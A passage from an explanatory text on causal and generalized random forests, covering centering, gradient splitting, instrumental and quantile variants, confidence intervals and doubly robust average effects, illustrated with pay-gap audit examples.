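|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying effects only | 0.71 | 7.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Confounding only | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Both | 3.54 | 8.61 | 1.55 | 0.57 |

Each earlier procedure did well in the situation that suited it and badly in the other, so an analyst had to guess which situation applied. Neither did well when both problems were present. The centered forest had the best or nearly the best result in every row. With both problems present, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 0.24, compared with 0.39 for the uncentered forest and 0.59 for the better of the earlier procedures.

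Doubling the data did not make up for the lack of centering. In the last row, the centered forest's figure with 800 observations was 0.93, better than the uncentered forest's 1.55 with 1,600.

The simulation is good evidence that centering helps when the confounders are in the data and a regression forest can learn their influence. It met both conditions, since a single recorded covariate caused all the confounding. Centering does not correct for confounders missing from the records, a common problem in fairness audits.

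After centering, an analyst can safely drop some confounders from the forest, but not all of them. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* suggests in a footnote that a centered forest needs only the covariates that might change the effect, since centering has already dealt with the confounders. Bénard and Josse (2023), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, prove that this is correct for confounders that don't influence the size of the effect. Dropping a confounder that does influence it can bias the estimate, even if the analyst only wants the average effect over the dropped covariate.

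Suppose an auditor centers pay and sex using age and job grade, then grows the forest on age alone. At age 40, half the staff are in a grade with equal numbers of women and men and no pay gap. The other half are in a grade that is 90% women, where the gap is $10 an hour. The average gap at age 40 is $5. But the regression weights each grade by e(1 − e), the variance of treatment within it, which is 0.25 in the first grade and 0.09 in the second, so it estimates a gap of (0.25 × 0 + 0.09 × 10)/0.34, or about $2.65. Bénard and Josse calculate a correction from a forest that keeps all the covariates. An auditor could also keep job grade in the forest and then average the estimates over grades.

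### Gradient splitting

Growing the trees takes most of the computing time. The score Δ compares the estimates in two children, so in principle the algorithm has to solve the moment equation in both children of every candidate split. A group of 1,000 people with 20 continuous covariates has about 20,000 candidate splits, so choosing one split in one tree would require solving about 40,000 equations.

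Athey and colleagues replace this search with two steps. In the labeling step, the algorithm solves the moment equation once, in the parent group, and gives each person a pseudo-outcome, a number that measures how much that person raises or lowers the parent's estimate. In the regression step, the algorithm runs an ordinary regression-tree split on these numbers, as if they were outcomes.

For a causal forest, the pseudo-outcome is

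ρᵢ = (Wᵢ − W̄)[Yᵢ − Ȳ − τ̂(Wᵢ − W̄)] / A

where W̄, Ȳ and τ̂ are the averages and the estimated effect in the parent, and A is the variance of treatment there. The expression in square brackets is the part of a person's outcome that the parent's estimate leaves unexplained. If a treated person did better than the estimate implies, or an untreated person did worse, then ρᵢ is positive and the effect near that person may be larger than average.

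For the four workers above, τ̂ is 3.08 and A is 1.04/4 = 0.26. The pseudo-outcomes are about 0.36 for workers 1 and 4 and about −0.36 for workers 2 and 3. If workers 1 and 4 are under 40 and the other two are older, a split at age 40 separates the positive numbers from the negative ones. Adding each child's average pseudo-outcome to the parent's estimate gives approximate effects of 3.43 and 2.72. Solving the equation exactly in each child gives 3.33 and 2.50. The approximation is off by as much as 0.22, but it still shows which child has the larger effect. It is used only to choose the split, and the final estimate comes from solving the weighted equation in full. Athey and colleagues prove that the approximate and exact scores nearly agree when the parent covers a narrow range of covariates and each child contains many people.

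The regression step is fast because it needs only running totals. With people sorted by age, moving the cut point past one more person adds that person's pseudo-outcome to one child's total and subtracts it from the other's. A single pass through the data therefore scores every possible cut on that covariate. *Efficient Log-Rank Updates for Random Survival Forests* (2025) calls this efficiency a major reason for the success of Breiman's forests, and applies a similar shortcut to survival forests, which predict how long people live or stay in a job. Survival forests usually score splits with a more complicated statistic. Updating it efficiently made a forest about three times as fast on 100,000 simulated people, with essentially the same accuracy.

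For a simple difference between treated and untreated averages, even the exact score can be computed quickly using running totals. Gradient splitting is more useful for quantities with no simple formula. It also lets existing software handle the search for splits, so a researcher with a new kind of question has to supply only the moment equation and its derivatives.

The method has a weakness when there are several treatments, because A is then a matrix that the algorithm has to invert in every group of every tree. If the treatments are highly correlated, the inverse is unstable. Fleischer, Stephens and Yang (2023), in *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees*, simulated two treatments with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, where the effect of one of them changed at a known point. As the correlation rose, the split points chosen by gradient splitting became highly variable. Their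 method leaves A out of the pseudo-outcome, which made the splits much more stable and the forest several times faster without a loss of accuracy. With a single treatment, A is a number that rescales every pseudo-outcome equally, so it doesn't affect which split is chosen.

### Quantiles and instruments

Changing the moment equation changes what the forest estimates. For a quantile, such as the pay level that 90% of similar workers fall below, the equation requires that 90% of the weighted outcomes lie below the estimate. The pseudo-outcome is then just whether a person's pay is above or below the parent group's 90th percentile.

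Nicolai Meinshausen used forest weights to estimate quantiles in 2006, but his trees split on average outcomes. Athey and colleagues compared his method with the generalized forest on 2,000 simulated observations with 40 covariates, only one of which mattered. When that covariate changed the average outcome, both methods detected the change. When it doubled the spread of outcomes but left the average alone, the generalized forest detected the change, but Meinshausen's method missed it completely because splitting on that covariate did not separate observations with different average outcomes. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) uses the same weights as the generalized forest to estimate much rarer extremes.

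A second extension deals with confounders that are missing from the data. It requires an instrument, a variable Z that changes the chance of treatment, is unrelated to the missing confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. If offers of a training course are random, the offer can serve as an instrument for taking the course. The effect is then a ratio,

τ(x) = Cov(Y, Z | X = x) / Cov(W, Z | X = x)

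which divides the instrument's influence on the outcome by its influence on treatment, much like the $20 and 10 hours above.

Athey and colleagues used this method to study whether having a third child leads mothers to stop working. Mothers with more children work less, but women who want large families may also be less interested in paid work. In 1998, the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans proposed using whether the first two children are of the same sex as an instrument. American parents are more likely to have a third child if the first two are of the same sex, and the sexes of the first two are effectively random. In 1980 census data on 334,535 married mothers with at least two children, the estimate from an ordinary instrumental-variable regression was that a third child reduced the chance that a mother worked by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about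 9 to 19. This estimate applies to mothers whose decision to have a third child depended on the sexes of the first two.

The forest allowed the effect to vary with the mother's age, education and race and with the father's income. It had 100,000 trees, each grown on 5% of the data, with at least 800 mothers in a leaf. The effect seemed to come mainly from families in which the father earned less, plausibly because richer families can pay for childcare. But the census recorded the father's income after the third child was born, and some fathers may have earned more because the mother had stopped working. The confidence intervals were wide despite the large sample, because the sexes of the first two children only slightly influence whether parents have a third.

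Fairness audits can rarely use this method. An instrument for race or sex would have to change a person's race or sex without affecting the outcome in any other way. Instruments are more useful for auditing a program, which may have used random offers or a lottery.

### Variants and comparisons

The orthogonal random forest is a later method for studies that need many covariates to remove confounding but only a few to describe how the effect varies. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that the original theory covers forests that use the same small set of covariates for both purposes. The theory of the orthogonal forest allows many confounders and accounts for errors in predicting the outcome and treatment from them. It still assumes that the effect varies only with the few covariates the analyst has selected.

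A doubly robust forest avoids that last assumption. It computes a doubly robust score for each person, then predicts the scores with an ordinary honest forest. Chernozhukov and colleagues compared it with a causal forest in a study of how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects household wealth. The two gave almost identical results. The estimated effect rose from about $5,000 at low incomes to about $22,000 at high ones, though both forests' estimates were very uncertain for the few people with the highest incomes. Both forests used all the covariates to describe the variation, so the comparison did not test the case where the doubly robust forest has an advantage.

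Local linear forests address a bias at the edges of the data. If an effect grows with age and the oldest person in the data is 65, all of that person's neighbors are younger, so the weighted estimate of that person's effect is too low. Rina Friedberg and colleagues proposed keeping the forest weights but fitting a sloping line through the neighbors, which can follow a trend up to the edge. Athey and colleagues had listed this edge bias among the unsolved problems of their method.

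Two variants from 2026 adapt causal forests to other kinds of data. *A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption* deals with policies that places adopt at different times, such as the expansion of Medicaid, the American health insurance program for people on low incomes. A forest that pools all the years may compare places that adopt the policy later with places that already have it. In simulations where the effect depended on the timing, the pooled forest had a large bias and its 95% intervals never contained the true overall effect, while the new forest was approximately unbiased. Both forests were approximately unbiased in the other simulations, so the problem depends on how effects develop over time. *Geodesic Causal Forests* extends causal forests to outcomes more complicated than a single number. It scores a split by how much it reduces a measure of error suited to those outcomes.

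The modified causal forest, which Michael Lechner proposed in 2018, handles confounding differently. Its splitting rule aims to reduce the error of the effect estimates and adds a penalty that is smaller when the two children have different shares of treated people. In the example of city and rural workers, the penalty is 36% lower for a split between city and countryside than for a split that leaves the shares equal, which makes the trees more likely to separate the two groups. The method also divides the data only once, using one half to grow all the trees and the other half for all the estimates. A generalized random forest divides the data again for each tree, so everyone can contribute to the estimates, but each person's weight comes from fewer trees.

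In *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning*, Lechner and Mareckova (2025) compared the two forests and double machine learning in 77 simulated settings. Double machine learning regresses doubly robust scores on the covariates. The table gives the typical error of the estimated effects for individual profiles in their main setting, where the average effect is about 1. Its second column shows how strongly the covariates predicted treatment.

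| Observations | Covariates predict treatment | Generalized random forest | Modified causal forest | Double machine learning, with a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | not at all | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.342 |
| 2,500 | moderately | 0.210 | 0.212 | 0.362 |
| 2,500 | strongly | 0.297 | 0.252 | 0.461 |
| 10,000 | not at all | 0.103 | 0.121 | 0.256 |
| 10,000 | moderately | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.274 |
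| 10,000 | strongly | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.418 |

Both forests were clearly more accurate than double machine learning, and neither was consistently better than the other. The modified forest did better in the smaller sample when covariates strongly predicted treatment, as in an audit where women and men have very different jobs and careers. Its estimate of the average effect was also less biased in that setting, with a bias of 0.046 compared with 0.090 for the generalized forest. With 10,000 observations, the generalized forest gave more accurate individual estimates in all three rows. The researchers, one of whom invented the modified forest, used each program's default settings.

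The generalized forest in this table differs slightly from the one that grf provides. The package centers each person's outcome and treatment using out-of-bag predictions, which come only from trees whose subsamples did not include that person. This is fast, but those trees were still trained on other people whose predictions depend on the person's outcome, so the separation is incomplete. Athey and colleagues recommended out-of-bag predictions as the practical choice, but noted that their theory matches cross-fitting more exactly. Cross-fitting divides the data into several parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the others.

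Lechner and Mareckova found that the package's default version was biased in many of their settings. They obtained the results above by first centering the outcomes with five-fold cross-fitting, and they advise users of grf to do the same. They call the default version "uncentred", but it does use out-of-bag centering, so their result does not contradict the earlier simulation. When the effect followed a U-shaped curve, however, the default version had less bias for the average effect, possibly because the first forest predicted the outcomes poorly. An auditor can run the forest both ways, and a large difference between the results would be a reason to check the outcome predictions before reporting any gap.

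## Confidence intervals and the conditions they need

To put a confidence interval around an estimated effect, an analyst has to know how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. Athey and colleagues prove a central limit theorem that describes this variation for generalized random forests. Under conditions on the data and on the trees,

(θ̂(x) − θ(x)) / σₙ(x) → N(0, 1)

as the number of observations, n, grows. Here θ(x) is the true value at x, θ̂(x) is the forest's estimate, σₙ(x) is the standard error, and N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 95% of that curve lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval.

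For a causal forest, θ(x) equals the treatment effect τ(x) only if unconfoundedness holds. If it fails, the interval can cover the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people with covariates x without covering the effect.

### Conditions on the data and the trees

The theorem assumes that the quantities the estimate depends on change gradually with the covariates. For a causal forest, these are the average outcome, the propensity score, the variance of treatment, and the covariance between treatment and outcome. A bonus that starts at exactly ten years of service makes average pay jump at that point, which breaks the condition. Treatment must also vary among people with the same covariates, which is the overlap condition.

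The covariates must also be spread out. Once each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every combination of values must have some chance of occurring, and no combination can be too common. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover personnel records, because no 20-year-old has 30 years of experience and a yes-or-no covariate such as part-time status takes only two values. Athey and colleagues' own simulations also break the smoothness condition, apparently without harm to the estimates.

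The trees must meet several conditions of their own:

- **Honesty.** The trees must use honest splitting, as grf's do by default.
- **Balance.** Every split must send at least a share ω of the parent's people to each child. If ω is 0.2, a group of 100 can split into 20 and 80 but not into 10 and 90.
- **Random choice of covariates.** At every split, each covariate must have at least a probability π of being the one the tree uses. Otherwise a tree could ignore a covariate completely, and its leaves would never become narrower in that direction. The grf package randomly varies how many covariates it considers at each split. When it considers only one, the tree has to use it, however unpromising it looks.
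- **Subsample size.** Each tree uses s observations, where s = n^β. The exponent β must be below 1, so that s becomes a smaller and smaller share of the data as n grows, but above a minimum, β_min.

### A forest that nobody can run

The proof starts from ordinary regression forests, which average the predictions of trees grown on random subsamples. Statisticians call an average over subsamples a U-statistic. In 1948, Wassily Hoeffding showed that a U-statistic can behave much like a sum with one term for each observation. Such a sum is approximately normal if no single term dominates it. Wager and Athey used this argument for their first causal forest. The argument doesn't apply directly to a generalized random forest, which solves one weighted equation instead of averaging the trees' estimates.

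Athey and colleagues get around this by inventing a regression forest that is almost equivalent. For a causal forest, they give each person the number

ρᵢ* = (Wᵢ − e(x)) [Yᵢ − m(x) − τ(x)(Wᵢ − e(x))] / [e(x)(1 − e(x))]

where m(x) is the average outcome at x. This is the pseudo-outcome from gradient splitting, with the true values at x in place of the parent group's estimates. The invented forest uses the real forest's weights to average these numbers:

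τ̃(x) = τ(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ(x) ρᵢ*

Nobody can run this forest, because its outcomes contain the unknown effect. But it is an ordinary average of trees, so τ̃(x) is approximately normal by Hoeffding's argument. To show that the real estimate is also approximately normal, Athey and colleagues first prove that it converges to τ(x). Close to the true value, the moment equation is almost linear, so solving it gives nearly the same answer as the sum above. They then prove that the difference between the two answers becomes negligible relative to the standard error.

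### How large the subsamples must be

The minimum exponent comes from comparing noise with bias. Apart from logarithmic factors, the standard error is about √(s/n), so smaller subsamples give a less noisy estimate. They also give trees with fewer splits and wider leaves, which increases bias because the estimate at x draws on people who are less like x.

The proof bounds the bias by calculating how wide a leaf could be in the worst case. Suppose ω is 0.2 and there are ten covariates, each used in a tenth of the splits, so π is 0.1. A split may leave only 20% of the people in the child that contains x, so a tree could go from 5,000 people to one in about 5.3 splits. On average, only 0.53 of those splits would use any given covariate. If each such split removes only 20% of the leaf's range in that covariate, the leaf still covers 0.8^0.53, or 89%, of the range of every covariate. This calculation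 is very pessimistic because it combines the largest possible loss of people with the smallest possible loss of range, and a split that removes 80% of the people usually removes much more than 20% of the range.

Requiring the bias to shrink faster than the standard error gives

β_min = 1 − [1 + (1/π) × log(1/ω) / log(1/(1 − ω))]⁻¹

With ω = 0.2, the ratio of logarithms is 1.609/0.223, or 7.21. Dividing by π = 0.1 gives 72.1, so β_min = 1 − 1/73.1, or about 0.986. No forest with ten covariates can have a larger π, because the ten probabilities add up to 1.

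With β just above 0.986, the forest's standard error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.007). The standard error of a simple average shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), so four times as much data halves it. At the forest's worst-case rate, halving the standard error would take about 10⁴⁴ times as much data. The theorem therefore guarantees that the intervals eventually become valid and narrow, but gives almost no information about how much data that takes. A forest can do much better than this if only a few covariates matter and the trees split on them.

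The exponent 0.986 describes how s should grow with n. It doesn't set s for a given sample, since halving every subsample would leave the exponent unchanged. In a sample of 10,000, n^0.986 is about 8,800, but the standard method for computing the interval requires subsamples of at most half the data. The formula would give less than half only for samples larger than 10²². Athey and colleagues ran their simulations with grf's default of s = n/2. Keeping that default at every sample size would violate the theorem's condition that s/n approach zero.

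### The bootstrap of little bags

The interval also requires σₙ(x), which can be estimated by half-sampling. The analyst computes the estimate from a random half of the data, subtracts the estimate from all the data, and repeats this with many different halves. The average squared difference estimates the variance of the full-data estimate. A simple average shows why. If outcomes have variance σ², the mean of n people has variance σ²/n and the mean of half of them has variance 2σ²/n. Because the half-sample is part of the full sample, their errors are correlated, and the difference between the two means has variance σ²/n, the same as the full-sample mean.

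Growing a separate large forest for every half-sample would take too long. The bootstrap of little bags, which Joseph Sexton and Petter Laake proposed in 2009, gets nearly the same answer from a single forest. The algorithm draws a half-sample, grows a small group of trees (a "little bag") using only people from that half, and repeats this with a new half-sample for each bag. All the trees together make up the forest.

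Trees in different bags differ partly because their half-samples differ, which is the variation that matters here. They also differ because each tree uses its own subsample and makes random choices. With only a few trees in a bag, this second kind of variation doesn't average out, so the algorithm estimates it from the differences within bags and subtracts it:

variance = (variance between bag averages) − (average variance within bags) / (ℓ − 1)

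where ℓ is the number of trees in a bag. Here is the calculation for a regression forest that predicts hourly pay in dollars, with four bags of two trees:

| Bag | Predictions of its two trees | Bag average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 |

The overall average is 4, and the bag averages have a variance of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Within each bag, one tree is 1 above the bag average and the other is 1 below, so the within-bag variance is 1. The estimated variance is 2.5 − 1/(2 − 1) = 1.5, which gives a standard error of about $1.22. If the trees had instead been 2 above and 2 below, the estimate would have been 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is impossible for a variance. Negative values occur when there are too few trees, and grf uses a Bayesian correction to avoid them.

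For a causal forest, the algorithm applies this formula to each tree's contribution to the moment equation, then divides the result by the square of the treatment variance near x to convert it to the units of the effect. Athey and colleagues prove that half-sampling gives the right variance in large samples under the conditions of their theorem, and that little bags give the same result as half-sampling when there are enough trees. *Confidence and Uncertainty Assessment for Distributional Random Forests* (2023) extends half-sampling to forests that estimate the whole distribution of outcomes at x.

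Little bags use the data less intensively because, as Lechner and Mareckova point out, each person's weight comes from only about a quarter of the trees. Half-sampling excludes the person from half the trees, and honest splitting uses the person's data only to choose splits in about half of the rest.

### Undersmoothing and the missing bias

The standard error measures only noise. The estimate is biased if the neighbors of x have different treatment effects, on average, from people at x, which happens at the edges of the data and wherever the effect peaks or dips. The interval is then centered on the wrong value, even though its width correctly reflects the noise.

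The coverage of a 95% interval is the share of samples in which it contains the true value. A bias of half a standard error reduces coverage to 92%, a bias of one standard error to 83%, and a bias of two to 48%. Collecting more data can lower coverage, because if the standard error halves while the bias stays the same, a bias of one standard error becomes a bias of two.

Statisticians usually deal with this by undersmoothing, which means making the neighborhood around x smaller than would give the most accurate estimate. This reduces bias but adds noise and widens the interval. In a forest, larger subsamples shrink the neighborhood because they allow the trees to make more splits. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) shows the trade-off for forests that predict average outcomes from correlated data, such as repeated measurements of the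 same patients. The subsample size with the best guarantee of accuracy balances squared bias against variance. The paper proves that estimates are approximately normal for larger subsamples, where variance outweighs squared bias.

The requirement that β exceed β_min is a form of undersmoothing, but it makes the bias negligible only as n grows without limit. In a sample of 5,000, the bias may still be large, and the analyst can't measure it without knowing the true effect. Athey and colleagues say that correcting the bias in a principled way is an unsolved problem.

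### Measured coverage

Simulations can show how much the bias matters, because the researcher knows the true effects. Athey and colleagues tested 95% intervals from centered instrumental forests with 4,000 trees. They ran each simulation 20 times and checked the intervals at 1,000 points each time. The treatment effect depended on only two or four of the covariates. The table covers effects that are the sum of a separate contribution from each of these covariates. Its last two columns give the share of intervals that contained the forest's own average estimate over repeated samples, which includes the bias.

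| Covariates that change the effect | All covariates | Contains true effect, n = 2,000 | Contains true effect, n = 16,000 | Contains forest's average, n = 2,000 | Contains forest's average, n = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 87% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 18 | 73% | 91% | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 6 | 78% | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| 4 | 18 | 59% | 78% | 96% | 96% |

The intervals described the noise well in every row, so the poor coverage of the true effect came from bias rather than from the variance estimate or the normal approximation. A constant bias would have to be about 1.7 standard errors to produce coverage of 59%. When the covariates combined in a more complicated way, coverage of the true effect in the last row was even lower, at 53% with 2,000 observations and 60% with 16,000.

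These forests used an instrument, so the percentages don't apply directly to an ordinary causal forest. The pattern probably does, because both kinds of forest average over neighbors and their intervals don't account for the resulting bias. An audit with 18 covariates and a few thousand employees is closer to the settings in the bottom half of the table than to the one in the top row.

Two later studies found similar problems in other forests. In *Nonparametric estimation of conditional densities by generalized random forests* (2023), 95% intervals had fairly stable coverage in two of three simulated designs. In the third, coverage was noticeably lower at one of the points tested, which the paper attributes to bias. *causalfe* (2026) presents a Python package that adapts causal forests to repeated observations of the same units. Its simulations followed 200 units over six periods, with 100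 repetitions each for no effect, a constant effect and a varying effect. Coverage was below 95%. The paper attributes this to the half-sample variance estimate, which tends to be too small with only a moderate number of trees. Growing more trees can correct that underestimate, but it doesn't reduce the bias in Athey and colleagues' table.

### Small leaves and worst-case errors

Without the balance condition, a tree can be unreliable even when the problem is easy. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Matias Cattaneo, Jason Klusowski and Ruiqi Yu, revised June 2026) studies single trees that always take the highest-scoring split that leaves neither child empty. The covariates are independent and continuous, and treatment is random, so there is no confounding. The effect is also the same for everyone, so neighbors of x can't bias the estimate.

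They prove that the largest error over all profiles can shrink more slowly than any power of n. For any exponent b between 0 and 1, the chance that this error exceeds a constant times n^(−b/2) does not fall to zero as the sample grows, and a smaller b means a slower rate. The lower bound on that chance is proportional to b, so the theorem doesn't imply that the slowest rates occur in most samples. But a worst-case guarantee has to hold in nearly all samples, so the theorem rules one out for these trees.

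The cause is a preference for lopsided splits. When the effect is constant, any difference between two children is noise, and the average score Δ is the same wherever the cut falls. But the highest score often occurs near an edge. If moving the cut grows the smaller child from 10 people to 20, half of its data is new and the score can change completely, whereas growing it from 500 to 510 barely changes the score. Cuts near an edge therefore provide many more independent chances of a high score from noise alone.

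Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu calculate a lower bound on the chance that a tree's first split leaves very few people in one child. In large samples of n people, the chance that one child receives at most n^b people is at least b/2.718. With b = 1/2, a tree grown on a million people has at least an 18% chance of starting with a child of 1,000 people or fewer. With b = 1/3, it has at least a 12% chance of starting with a child of 100 or fewer. Anyone in such a child gets an estimate based on very little data.

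Honesty doesn't solve this, because using fresh data doesn't make the leaf larger. In the theorem, honesty removes only a factor of √(log log n), about 1.6 for a million people.

The average error can be small even when estimates in small leaves are imprecise. Suppose half of the people in a leaf are treated and outcomes have variance σ². An honest estimate from n_L people then has variance 4σ²/n_L, which is large in a small leaf. But the leaf contains only a share n_L/n of the population, so every leaf contributes the same amount, 4σ²/n, to the average squared error. The average error therefore depends mainly on the number of leaves, not on how unequal their sizes are. Cattaneo and colleagues prove bounds of this form, with extra logarithmic factors, for trees with and without honesty, but only when the true effect is constant.

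Their simulations used 1,000 people, two evenly spread covariates and a treatment with no effect, repeated 2,000 times. The typical error was smallest near the center of the data and grew toward the edges. It also grew with each level of depth from one to five, with or without honesty. They found the same pattern in data from a randomized American study of job training, after shuffling the covariates within the treated and untreated groups to remove any real relationship with the outcome. Errors were largest where the data were sparse, so an auditor should be especially cautious about estimates for the oldest workers, the highest earners and others with extreme values in the records.

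This result does not contradict the central limit theorem for forests. The theorem requires balanced splits, which rule out the tiny child nodes, and it concerns the error at one fixed profile, not the worst error over all profiles. A forest also averages over many trees, so a lopsided split in any one tree has less influence. Cattaneo and colleagues describe whether normal approximations hold for forests of unrestricted trees as an open problem.

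Setting a minimum number of people per leaf is not enough to meet the balance condition. Cattaneo and colleagues note that the causalTree package requires two treated and two untreated people in each leaf by default, and its example code requires 20 of each. A split of a million people that leaves 20 treated and 20 untreated people in one child would satisfy the stricter setting. Requiring a minimum share in each child prevents this but makes small groups harder to isolate. If a treatment works only for the 1% of people with the lowest values of one covariate, an unrestricted tree can separate them with one split, while a tree that must put at least 20% of the people it splits in each child (ω = 0.2) needs at least three.

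### Intervals for many profiles

The intervals from Athey and colleagues' theorem are pointwise, meaning that 95% coverage applies to each profile separately, but auditors usually look at several profiles. If a report gives 95% intervals for 20 kinds of employee, and each interval has exactly the right coverage, on average one of the 20 will miss its true value. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all 20 contain their true values is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An auditor who searches the 20 for the largest gap and reports only that interval can't claim 95% coverage for it.

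Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true values in 95% of samples. Ritzwoller and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Order-Explicit Linearization of High-Dimensional U-Statistics*, construct them by half-sampling:

1. Choose the profiles and estimate the effect at each one.
2. Recompute all the estimates on a random half of the data.
3. At each profile, divide the change in the estimate by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value across all the profiles.
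4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many half-samples, and find the value that 95% of the recorded maximums fall below.
5. Use that value in place of 1.96 in every interval.

If the errors were independent, the multiplier would be about 3.0 for 20 profiles, making each interval roughly 50% wider, and about 4.1 for 1,000. Similar profiles share many neighbors, so their errors are correlated and the multiplier is smaller. An auditor who fixes the list of profiles in advance can search it for the largest gap, because the intervals allow for errors anywhere on the list.

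Ritzwoller and Syrgkanis prove that the coverage of these intervals approaches the intended level, even if there are far more profiles than people in the sample. Comparable earlier results covered only subsamples smaller than about the cube root of the sample size, or roughly 20 people in a sample of 10,000, but forests need much larger subsamples to control their bias. The new proof allows subsamples nearly as large as the full sample, provided that the trees are honest and the predictions of outcome and treatment are sufficiently accurate.

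The bound on the coverage error is too loose to be reassuring in practice. One term is proportional to (s/n)^(1/4) times logarithmic factors. With s = n^0.99 and a million people, (s/n)^(1/4) alone is 0.97, and a coverage error that large would make the interval worthless.

Their simulation results are more encouraging. They modeled the simulation on a randomized trial in Ghana of a program to help very poor households, with assets two years later as the outcome. The effect could vary with consumption and assets before the program. In the real data, the 90% simultaneous intervals were clearly above zero only for people who had few assets but relatively high consumption. In simulated data between 1 and 7.5 times as large as the trial, the intervals contained all the true effects somewhat more often than the intended 90%. This is a much easier problem than the 18-covariate simulations above,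 because the effect varied with only two covariates.

The same simulation shows why choosing the subsample size s is difficult. When each subsample was 5% of the data, increasing the sample size reduced the bias but did not narrow the intervals. When each subsample had a fixed number of people, increasing the sample size narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the bias.

Simultaneous intervals don't protect an auditor who uses the same data to define the groups and to estimate the gap in the most extreme one. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulates a clinical trial at the borderline of having no harmed subgroup. A search using a causal forest reported a false harmed subgroup in 98% of 500 simulations, and the ordinary estimate of harm in the selected group averaged 131% above the true effect in that group. Repeating the search on resampled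 data helped correct the estimate, but the accuracy of the correction depended on the method. Compared with a standard analysis of the correct subgroup, the uncorrected estimate was 62% too high. One resampling method brought it to within about 7%, while a full bootstrap overcorrected and left it about 24% too low.

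## Average effects and tests for real variation

A confidence interval for the effect at a single profile is often too wide to be useful, because only part of the data is used to estimate it. An analyst can estimate the average effect over a population much more precisely, because that estimate uses everyone's data. It is harder to determine how much the effect varies, because a forest's estimates nearly always differ between profiles, even when the true effect is the same for everyone. The analyst therefore needs a way to tell real variation from noise.

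### Doubly robust scores

Sverdrup, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *An introduction to grf*, advise against estimating the average effect by averaging the forest's estimates τ̂(Xᵢ) over everyone in the data, because the errors are too large and don't cancel out. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. In the earlier example of two job grades, a forest grown on age alone estimated the pay gap at age 40 at $2.65 when the true average was $5, and averaging that estimate over a thousand 40-year-olds would still give $2.65.

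A doubly robust score corrects each person's estimate using the part of their outcome that the models failed to predict. The formula in grf is

Γ̂ᵢ = τ̂(Xᵢ) + (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / (ê(Xᵢ)[1 − ê(Xᵢ)]) × [Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ, Wᵢ)]

where μ̂(Xᵢ, Wᵢ) = m̂(Xᵢ) + (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) τ̂(Xᵢ) is the outcome predicted from the person's covariates and actual treatment. All the predictions are out-of-bag.

Worker 1 in the earlier table of four had a 40% chance of taking the training program, took it, and earned $2 an hour more than the covariates predicted. The estimated effect was $3.08, so the program should account for 0.6 × 3.08, or $1.85, of the extra pay, which leaves $0.15 unexplained. The multiplier is 0.6/(0.4 × 0.6) = 2.5, so the correction is $0.38 and the score is $3.46. For a treated person the multiplier always equals 1/ê. Only 40% of workers like this one took the program, so each one who did represents 2.5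 such workers.

The other three scores are $2.69, $2.69 and $3.46. The average of all four, $3.08, is the estimated average effect. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of workers, or $0.44/2 = $0.22. Four workers are too few for that figure to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for 4,000.

The corrections cancel out for these workers, but not in the example of the two job grades. In the grade with no pay gap, the estimate of $2.65 is too high and the corrections average −$2.65. In the grade with a $10 gap, they average +$7.35. The two grades are equally large, so the overall correction is +$2.35, which brings the estimate to the correct $5.

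The average of the doubly robust scores is consistent if either the outcome predictions or the propensity scores are right, which is how the scores got their name. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. For example, if the propensity scores are about 10% too high and the predictions of treated people's pay are $1 too high, the estimate is off by about 10 cents. The standard error can therefore shrink as fast as that of a simple average.

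Sverdrup and colleagues apply the method to an experiment that randomly assigned Brazilian high schools to a financial education program. The data cover about 17,000 students at 850 schools. The program raised scores on a test of financial proficiency by 4.35 points on average (standard error 0.52), or 0.3 standard deviations. The standard error allows for similarities between students at the same school.

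### Choosing whose average to estimate

When effects vary, different populations have different average effects. grf's *Get doubly robust estimates of average treatment effects* lists four choices of population. The table applies them to the two job grades (one is 50% women and has no pay gap, the other is 90% women and has a gap of $10 an hour), with being a woman as the treatment.

| Population | Weight given to each profile | Average gap |
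|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | $5.00 |
| The treated (women) | e(x) | $6.43 |
| The untreated (men) | 1 − e(x) | $1.67 |
| The overlap-weighted population | e(x)(1 − e(x)) | $2.65 |

The women's figure is the highest because most women at this firm work in the grade with the gap. It is the relevant figure for how much the firm's women lose. The men's figure describes the gap in the kinds of jobs men hold.

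The overlap-weighted figure describes people whose covariates are common in both groups. The weight falls from 0.25 for a profile with equal numbers of women and men to about 0.01 where 99% are women. The statisticians Fan Li, Kari Lock Morgan and Alan Zaslavsky recommended these weights in 2018 for data with propensity scores close to 0 or 1, a frequent problem in audits. In such data, the other averages can depend on a few people with very large multipliers. However, jobs held almost entirely by one sex count for very little in the overlap-weighted figure. If the gap is largest in those jobs, as it is here, the figure understates the average for everyone. An auditor who reports it should say which employees it mostly describes.

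In a trial that gives everyone the same chance of treatment, all four populations have the same average effect.

### The calibration test

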